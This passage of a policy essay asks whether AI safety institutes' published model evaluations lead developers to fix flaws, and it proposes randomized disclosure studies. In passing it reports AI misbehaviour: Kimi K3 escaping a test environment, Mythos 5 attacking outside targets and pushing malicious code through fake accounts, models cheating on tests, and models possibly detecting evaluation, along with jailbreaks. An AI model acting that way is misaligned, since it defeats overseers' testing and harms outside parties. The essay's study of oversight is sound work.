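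In December 2025, CAISI published its results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It judged the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. It tied with V3.1 at 40% on another. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI gave no results for jailbreaks or hijacking this time.

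The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek reported results level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but on CAISI's tests the model performed more like the eight-month-old GPT-5. The gap was widest on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, for example, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

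### Kimi K3, four days before its release for download

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted.

The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine on which OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The leading American models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

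The institutes also ran K3 through The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged step 28.5. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The comparison with the American models covers only ability, because the institutes had switched off those models' safeguards.

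### Looking for a response

| Published | Model | Finding the developer could act on | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Easy to hijack and jailbreak | No response found |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Heavy censorship in Chinese | No response found |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weaker than DeepSeek's own figures suggested | No response found |
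| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop attempts at hacking | No response found |

DeepSeek had seven months between the first evaluation and V4 Pro, long enough to train a model that resists hijacking better. But CAISI tested V4 Pro only for ability and cost, so the institutes' published results can't show whether DeepSeek ignored the findings or quietly fixed the problem. Repeating the 2025 security tests on V4 Pro could show which, and would be fairly simple because both R1-0528 and V4 Pro can be downloaded.

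The K3 case comes closer to a real test of publication, because the finding appeared four days before Moonshot released the model's parameters, a step it couldn't reverse. The company could have postponed the release or promised stronger safeguards. It went ahead under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This is weak evidence against an effect of publication, because four days is very little time to retrain a model, and the main finding, that K3 was well behind the American models, gave Moonshot a reason to proceed.

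That July, UK AISI wrote that it planned to run its standard hacking tests on K3 once the parameters were released. Its list of posts included no such results as of late October.

Moonshot sometimes responds to outside findings. Mindgard, a private company that tests the security of AI systems, found a jailbreak that worked on Kimi K2.6 and a version of K3 called K3 Swarm. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, an account of a BBC report. By Mindgard's account, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked it for comment. Moonshot then told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and welcomed third-party testing, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.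 In an email to Mindgard, it added that its models had refused most requests of this kind in its own tests.

If Mindgard is right about the order of events, Moonshot did not reply to two emails and a blog post but did answer a question from a large broadcaster. Mindgard isn't a government institute, so the case doesn't belong in the table, but it suggests that publication may influence Moonshot mainly when the press takes an interest. Even then, Moonshot does not always respond. In August the security company Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped from a test environment made by UK AISI, and Moonshot gave Bloomberg no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

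### What the developer of an open-weight model can still change

Once Moonshot has released a model for download, it can't recall the copies or force anyone to update them. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists this as one attraction for users, who can build on a model that its provider can't change or shut down. But quickly repairing a single flaw, the most common response in the American cases, would therefore protect only some of a Chinese model's users.

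Moonshot could still add filters to the Kimi assistant, which it runs itself. Both companies could also train their next models differently, test for dangerous abilities before releasing the parameters, or keep the parameters of their most capable models private. Most of these responses would take months to show, so it is too early to expect much visible change from the K3 assessment.

Governments have put little pressure on such developers. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review process the White House settled in August 2026 covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of them.

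### Safety findings or trade policy?

A Chinese developer might also ignore an American evaluation because it looks like an attempt to help American competitors. Considerable evidence supports that reading. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The phrase "adversary AI" appeared in Chinese coverage, including South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). The report also covered prices and download figures, which are more relevant to commercial competition than to safety. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition.

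The institutes also treated the two groups of companies differently. CAISI had reported flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic privately, and the companies had time to repair most of them before describing them publicly that September. Eighteen days later, DeepSeek's flaws appeared in a press release with a statement from a cabinet minister.

The K3 assessment came out in an even worse atmosphere, in the same week that American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, that is, of training K3 on the output of an American model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim. The institutes' assessment doesn't repeat the accusation, but Moonshot's managers would have read both within a few days.

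The argument against this reading is based on how the institutes did the work. For V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which was awkward for American companies and reversed the finding on cost from the previous September. UK AISI put its name to the K3 assessment even though Britain has no large AI developer to protect. In separate tests of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, UK AISI also found that Chinese models were behind, though only by four to seven months in hacking.

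Lutnick's statement and the choice of models clearly show a political purpose, but there is no good evidence that it distorted the measurements. An engineer at DeepSeek could disregard the statement and check the 94% figure in an afternoon or two. Even a company that suspected the evaluation was part of a trade campaign would have a commercial reason to fix the flaw, because doing so would deprive its rivals of an argument. Neither company is known to have said how it interpreted the evaluations, so attributing their silence to trade politics is still a guess.

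### Mythos 5.1

A developer that is party to the agreements can also withhold a model from the institutes. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The news came out on 9 September, when the Financial Times reported it. The same day, Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

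UK AISI lost important access, though less than the headlines implied. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Mythos lets approved researchers do biology and hacking work that Fable blocks. UK AISI could presumably test Fable 5.1 as any customer could. Without Mythos, it couldn't measure how dangerous the underlying model was, and it had no chance to report a problem before launch.

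On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The report came two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

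### Retaliation or compliance?

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 four weeks after UK AISI published its report on the July incident, which mostly involved Mythos 5. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so another such report would have come at a bad time. It gave no reason for withholding the model. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that Anthropic was retaliating, or was at least wary of a tester that publishes embarrassing results. The other explanation is that it was doing what the US government wanted.

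| Fact | If Anthropic was avoiding UK AISI | If Anthropic was following Washington |
|---|---|---|
| The launch came four weeks after the incident report | Expected | A coincidence |
| Nobody outside the United States received Mythos 5.1 | Surprising, as leaving out UK AISI would have been enough | Expected |
| The White House made the same request to OpenAI | Unrelated | Expected |
| UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 in July | Expected, as the report came later | Expected only if the policy had since become stricter |
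| Access returned after the White House changed its mind | Surprising | Expected |

Ticong asks why Mythos 5.1 was different when UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which was also limited to American organisations. Judging by the dates, the reason may be that the US government tightened its control during the summer. In June the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). That month the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in late July. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for which partners could use their most sensitive models, according to The Next Web's *The White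 House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

The best evidence from Anthropic itself is its launch post, which enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* reports in Greek. In the post, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. The US government was therefore already involved in decisions about foreign access on 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico's story.

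Two facts fit this explanation less well. First, nobody has given the date of the White House request, so it could have come after the launch of Mythos 5.1. In early September, some British officials still only suspected that the request had been made, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times. Second, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, which seems to contradict a policy covering "every new frontier model". But the policy only required American testing to come first, and OpenAI had been planning government tests of Astra since early August.

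OpenAI's behaviour also counts against the idea that bad publicity makes developers withdraw from testing. UK AISI reported on 21 July that OpenAI's models had cheated more often than Anthropic's, and OpenAI still gave the institute Astra to test a few weeks later.

Compliance with the White House explains the reduced access much better than the incident report's publication does. If reduced access counts as a response, publication is a "possible" cause only because nothing rules it out. Anthropic might have resisted the White House harder for a tester it had no reason to fear, but nobody outside the company could tell.

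The June directive also adds to what is known about Claude Fable 5. Minval Politika reports that Washington imposed the restrictions after the authorities discovered a jailbreak, and that Anthropic then withdrew its most advanced models worldwide for several weeks. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and could have found the jailbreak, but neither account mentions CAISI. A CAISI finding is therefore a "possible" cause of the directive.

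### The present state of access

The White House reversed the restriction after Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied against it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. Narayan announced on 12 October, 18 days after Politico's report, that the institute had access to the latest models, but The Indian Express noted that he didn't specify all of them.

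Diario TI reported that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its November release. This is firm evidence that OpenAI had either resumed sharing its newest flagship model with the institute or never stopped. It is unknown whether UK AISI also received GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Anthropic's position is less certain. The reported reversal applied to both companies, and nobody has said that Anthropic is still withholding anything. But UK AISI is not known to have published a test of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and its December results cover only OpenAI models. The evidence suggests only that the American obstacle has gone, and either company could still refuse testing.

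### How access shapes the evidence

If developers choose which models the institutes may test, the published findings will come mostly from developers willing to be tested. Suppose ten companies each have ten flaws in their closed models. Five give an institute access and fix eight flaws each. The other five refuse access, and would have fixed only two each if someone had reported them. The published record would show developers fixing 80% of flaws, but all ten companies together would fix only 50% if every flaw were reported.

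A developer could also select among its own models, submitting those it feels confident about and withholding the one that worries it. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for that reason. Whatever the reason, the public has an independent figure for how often Mythos 5 attacked outside targets during UK AISI's July tests, but only Anthropic's own estimate from a simulation for Mythos 5.1.

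Cooperation can also make a company look worse. In December, newspapers reported that OpenAI's models had beaten Britain's hardest hacking test, and no Anthropic or Google model appeared in the results. Those models may have been missing only because UK AISI had not tested them in time, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's were the most dangerous.

Testing open-weight models partly corrects the bias, because their developers can't refuse. But the institutes know much less about these models. They tested K3 for at most a week before publishing, without the months of cooperation they had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Findings about Chinese models are therefore likely to be simpler, and they give the developer less of the detail that makes a problem easy to fix.

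### Does UK AISI publish more gently?

An institute has a reason to soften what it writes about companies that can withdraw its access to their models. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that September, UK AISI's chief executive, De Zoete, wrote that "trusted relationships" enabled the institute to test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry, according to Mint.

The institute has seemed willing to publish critical findings since then. It published its post on Astra's supply-chain attacks on 28 September, four days after the public learned that it might lose access to new American models. The title in AISI's list of posts names the model and the behaviour, and the results contradicted a statement OpenAI had made at launch. Six weeks after that post, OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra. On 23 October, 11 days after the minister's announcement about access, UK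 AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute openly disagreed with Anthropic about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they had detected that they were being evaluated.

If fear of losing access slowed publication, the institutes would probably publish faster on companies that give them no access, but publication times show no consistent pattern. The institutes took 7 days for Kimi K3, compared with 13 to 28 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-6 Astra, but CAISI took 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking. The K3 assessment was also preliminary, with few tests, and Moonshot's release date gave the institutes a reason to hurry.

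The subjects of the posts are more suggestive. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 became public through OpenAI's system cards. None of the institute's own posts from 2026 is mainly about a jailbreak of a named American model. With Kimi K3, however, the failure of the safeguards was one of the headline findings. The institute may be showing restraint towards a partner. It may also be exercising ordinary caution, because an account of a working jailbreak can help attackers. That risk didn't arise with K3, whose safeguards hadn't resisted, so there was no technique to reveal.

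Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes a remark from the December post, in which UK AISI says it believes the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". In context, this almost certainly refers to the limits of the test rather than to anything the institute held back.

UK AISI isn't known to have denied softening its findings, perhaps because nobody has publicly accused it of doing so. De Zoete's letter addressed a different concern, that the institute was losing access. The Cabinet Office told ITPro in September that the UK would keep testing the most advanced models and use evidence to guide its policy decisions. Neither statement included a promise about publication. The institute could address the question of softening more convincingly by stating in each post whether the developer had seen a draft and what changes the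 developer requested.

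## What comparison across many findings could show

Few of the cases so far show that publication changed what a developer did, but publication could still have a large effect on average. If it raised the chance that a developer fixes a flaw from 30% to 50%, developers would fix about 50 of 100 published flaws, including about 30 that they would have fixed anyway. The other 20 fixes would be the effect of publication, but process tracing might not identify any of them because they could look exactly like the rest.

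To measure the average effect of publication, a researcher would ideally know what the developer would have done about each published flaw if it had not been published. Nobody can observe that, so the best alternative is to compare two groups of flaws or developers. The groups have to be similar, but they may not be, because institutes don't choose what to publish at random.

### Difference-in-differences

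One way to deal with groups that start out different is to compare how much each group changed. This method is called difference-in-differences. Applied to developers named in a publication, the formula is:

effect = (named after − named before) − (unnamed after − unnamed before)

In a hypothetical example, an institute tests models from ten developers and measures how often each model complies with harmful requests when jailbroken. It names five of the developers in a report. Six months later, it repeats the test on models from all ten.

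| Developers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five named | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Five not named | 55% | 40% | −15 points |
| Difference | | | −15 points |

The named developers improved by 30 points, but the others improved by 15 without being named, so the report's estimated effect is the remaining 15 points rather than the full 30. Comparing only the final scores would give 10 points, which is too low because the named developers started out worse.

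The method assumes that without the report, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier tests.

The assumption would probably fail if the institute named the five developers with the worst scores. Some of those scores would be bad partly by chance and would improve on the next test even without publication, so publication would look more effective than it was.

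Developers that a report doesn't name can also respond to it by checking their own models for the same flaw. The method would then underestimate the report's effect, because the comparison group would have improved too. Something similar happens in the software industry, where *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time a company takes to repair a flaw depends partly on which other companies share it, even companies that sell to different markets.

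### Do software companies repair public flaws faster?

The best-known evidence on the effect of publication comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied whether disclosing a flaw to the public makes the company release a fix sooner. It compared public flaws with flaws that only the company knew about. Some flaws moved from the second group to the first during the study because they became public before the company had fixed them.

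An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), used records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security website. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch a flaw. In a study of patching times, this normally means that if a secret flaw had a 1% chance of being patched on a given day, a public one would have about a 2.4% chance. Immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

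The study also found that companies patched severe flaws faster than less severe ones, and that they responded more slowly when CERT wasn't involved. The team suggested that CERT might have better lines of communication with companies, or that companies might find its analysis useful. The CERT result is encouraging for the institutes, which also offer developers a regular contact and detailed technical reports. It suggests that a company's response may depend on who reports a flaw, as well as on whether the public hears about it.

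The main weakness is that nobody assigned the flaws to the two groups at random. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed the study's data for 2001–2003. In the raw data, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, the opposite of the study's conclusion. The post suggests this was because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies prioritised them.

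The post then adjusted for severity, year and type of company, and concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to patch on average. The gap was about 90% for mild flaws and 13% for severe ones. But its printed results don't seem to support this. The model estimates the chance of a patch at any given time, and on average that chance is higher for private flaws, at least as the post defines its variables. Either the post describes one of the variables backwards or its conclusion is the wrong way round. The post also says that the model fits the data very poorly.

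The re-analysis therefore doesn't confirm or refute the original result. It mainly shows that simply comparing public and private flaws can mislead, and that the answer may depend heavily on how researchers adjust for severity.

### Face-analysis companies named in an audit

A 2018 audit of face-analysis software comes closer to the institutes' work, because outsiders tested commercial AI systems and published results that named the companies. *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

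*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, 15 months after the original measurements. It used the same photographs, which nobody had given to the companies or the public in the meantime. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the original audit hadn't named.

The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups of people. The overall error rates for the named companies in 2018 are calculated from the reported improvements.

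| Company | Named in the audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |
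| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |

The named companies all improved a great deal and did better in 2018 than the unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. But the study can't give a difference-in-differences estimate, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they might have improved just as much from a worse start.

The named companies' overall error fell by about 7.2 percentage points on average. To have improved as much, Amazon and Kairos would have needed an average error of nearly 15% in 2017, which is higher than IBM's, the highest of the three named companies. That is possible but not very likely, so the named companies probably improved more.

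It is harder to tell whether publication prompted the updates. The auditors had sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, 52 days before the public launch, with the other companies' names removed from each copy. IBM already had results from an updated product when the study became public, so it could have been responding to the private report, to the approaching publication date, or to both. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit as a whole influenced them.

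The comparison group was also imperfect. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos partly because it had publicly responded to the original audit, so the audit had affected it too. With only five companies, chance is also hard to rule out. There are ten ways to choose three companies from five, so even if the audit had no effect, three companies named at random would have had a 1 in 10 chance of being the three that later did best.

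IBM's own figures show why an independent retest matters. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. The retest found an error rate of 16.97%.

### What carries over to AI models

The audit study provides a good model for retesting. An institute can keep its test questions secret, use them to test several companies' products on the same day, and publish the scores with the companies' names. Naming several companies at once may also put more pressure on each, because none wants customers to see it falling behind the others.

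Four things make the institutes' case harder:

- **There are few developers.** CAISI has announced agreements with only five. If an institute named three developers out of six, the chance of picking the three that later improved most would still be 1 in 20, even if naming them had no effect.
- **Models change quickly.** OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A study that waits a year for a repair may be comparing products that have little in common.
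- **Private reports usually come first.** Software researchers could study flaws that became public at once. For the institutes, the useful comparison is between a private report followed by publication and a private report alone.
- **There may be no stable version to retest.** A face-analysis product had one narrow task, which stayed the same after an update. A developer can change a chatbot's filters, instructions and monitoring at any time, sometimes without telling anyone, or withdraw the model altogether.

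Publication also puts a different kind of pressure on AI developers. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, criminals can use it, so the company has an urgent reason to fix it. The institutes leave out details that would help attackers, so their publications mostly threaten a developer's reputation. Leaving out those details makes the publications safer but could also make them less effective, so the 29 days from the patching study shouldn't be treated as a forecast for AI developers.

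### A study the institutes could run

The institutes could measure the effect of publication much better than any outsider, because they know about the private reports and control most of the publication dates. They would need a register of findings, some random assignment and retests.

The register would list every finding on the day the institute reports it to the developer, before anyone knows what the developer will do. It could use the fields of the coding sheet described earlier, plus severity. At least a confidential version of the register would have to include findings the institute never publishes. The institute would write down in advance what counts as a repair, such as a jailbreak's success rate falling below 5%.

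The institute would then assign publication dates at random. It might publish half the suitable findings 45 days after the private report and the other half after 180 days, then compare how many flaws in each group developers had fixed by day 150. Every developer would have received a private report, so those reports couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Random assignment would also make the groups similar on average in severity and everything else, so the study wouldn't need the parallel trends assumption.

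The institute would have to decide whether to tell developers the publication date. If developers know it from the start, the study measures the combined effect of the deadline and the publication. Measuring both is probably more useful to an institute choosing a disclosure policy, since a developer may work hardest just before the deadline. Keeping the date secret would isolate the effect of publication, but developers might reasonably refuse to cooperate.

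Some findings should never enter the draw. If people need a warning to protect themselves, as the open-source maintainers did when agents attacked their projects in July 2026, the institute can't ethically wait 180 days for an experiment. Nor should it publish a working jailbreak after 45 days if even a general description would help attackers. Leaving these findings out would make the study safe but limit its conclusions, because publication might have a quite different effect for the most dangerous flaws.

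Retests would show whether the repairs worked. The institute should use tasks it has never published or shown to the developer, so that the developer can't pass by training its model on known examples. It should also test the old version of the model alongside the new one where it can. The people who judge the results shouldn't know which findings were in the early group.

Developers might dislike this arrangement and could refuse access. But an institute that reports privately and waits at least 45 days before publishing treats them no worse than many security researchers treat a company whose software has a flaw. The institute could also start with findings about open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission and whose old versions remain available. The comparison would then mainly measure whether the developer's next model was better.

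### How many findings the study would need

A small study could easily miss a real effect. The usual standard is to choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% "power"), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

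Here p₁ and p₂ are the repair rates in the two groups and p̄ is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power.

| Repair rate with late publication | Repair rate with early publication | Findings needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |

To detect a rise from 30% to 50%, the study would need about 186 findings. If the institutes produced 40 suitable findings a year, collecting that many would take more than four and a half years. In about 15 months, the study could detect only a very large effect.

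These figures assume the findings are independent, but findings about the same company tend to have similar outcomes. A company with a good security team may fix nearly everything, and one redesign may fix five flaws at once.

If the institute assigned whole companies to early or late publication, the similarity among findings within each company would make the study too small. Statisticians measure this similarity by a correlation, ρ. With k companies that have equal numbers of findings, even an unlimited number of findings is equivalent to no more than k ÷ ρ independent ones. Ten companies and a modest correlation of 0.1 would therefore give the equivalent of at most 100 independent findings, well short of 186, however long the study ran.

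The institute should instead assign each finding separately, so that every company has some in both groups. Differences between companies would then largely cancel out. The study would still need more than 93 findings in each group if one repair often fixed several flaws, or if publishing one finding prompted a company to fix others that were still secret. The institute could reduce the second problem by assigning related findings together, but this would leave fewer independent units to compare.

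A smaller study could still be worth running, provided nobody treats a failure to find an effect as proof that there isn't one. The register would be useful even without the experiment. For example, an institute could publish how many flaws it reported in a year and what share developers fixed within 90 days, without naming a company or describing a flaw.

### Has any official body measured the influence?

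No known official review has measured how much the institutes' findings change what developers do. The official documents mostly describe the institutes' activities or concern other subjects.

In Britain, the obvious candidate is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs UK AISI. In its first evaluation strategy, DSIT promised to make evaluation integral to its policy-making. In December 2025 it was still working out its priority outcomes and how to measure them, according to *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), an overview by the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament. DSIT (2026) published its next annual report and accounts on 14 July, and that would be the natural place to look for a measure of UK AISI's performance.

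In a written answer to Parliament on 27 March 2026, the minister Narayan said that the institute works with developers to measure what AI can do and recommends ways to reduce the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Measuring the institute's influence would require counting how many of those recommendations developers followed. No parliamentary committee is known to have published such a count.

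AISI gives more numbers in its own account of 2025, such as the 30-odd models it had tested and a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. These numbers measure AISI's output, and an institute could double the number of models it tests without leading any developer to change a safeguard.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed how agencies buy AI. GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. Whether CAISI influences developers is a different question. A bill in Congress has a section on CAISI and another headed "Progress report", but that report could easily consist of the same kind of activity counts.

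NIST, CAISI's parent agency, proposed using a "theory of change" to judge whether AI standards achieve their goals, according to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. A theory of change sets out each step by which an activity is expected to produce a result, so that evaluators can check which step failed. For the institutes, the steps would run from a finding to a private report, a repair, a successful retest and less misuse by real attackers. The institutes already hold most of the records needed to check the first two steps, and they could produce the evidence for the retest themselves.
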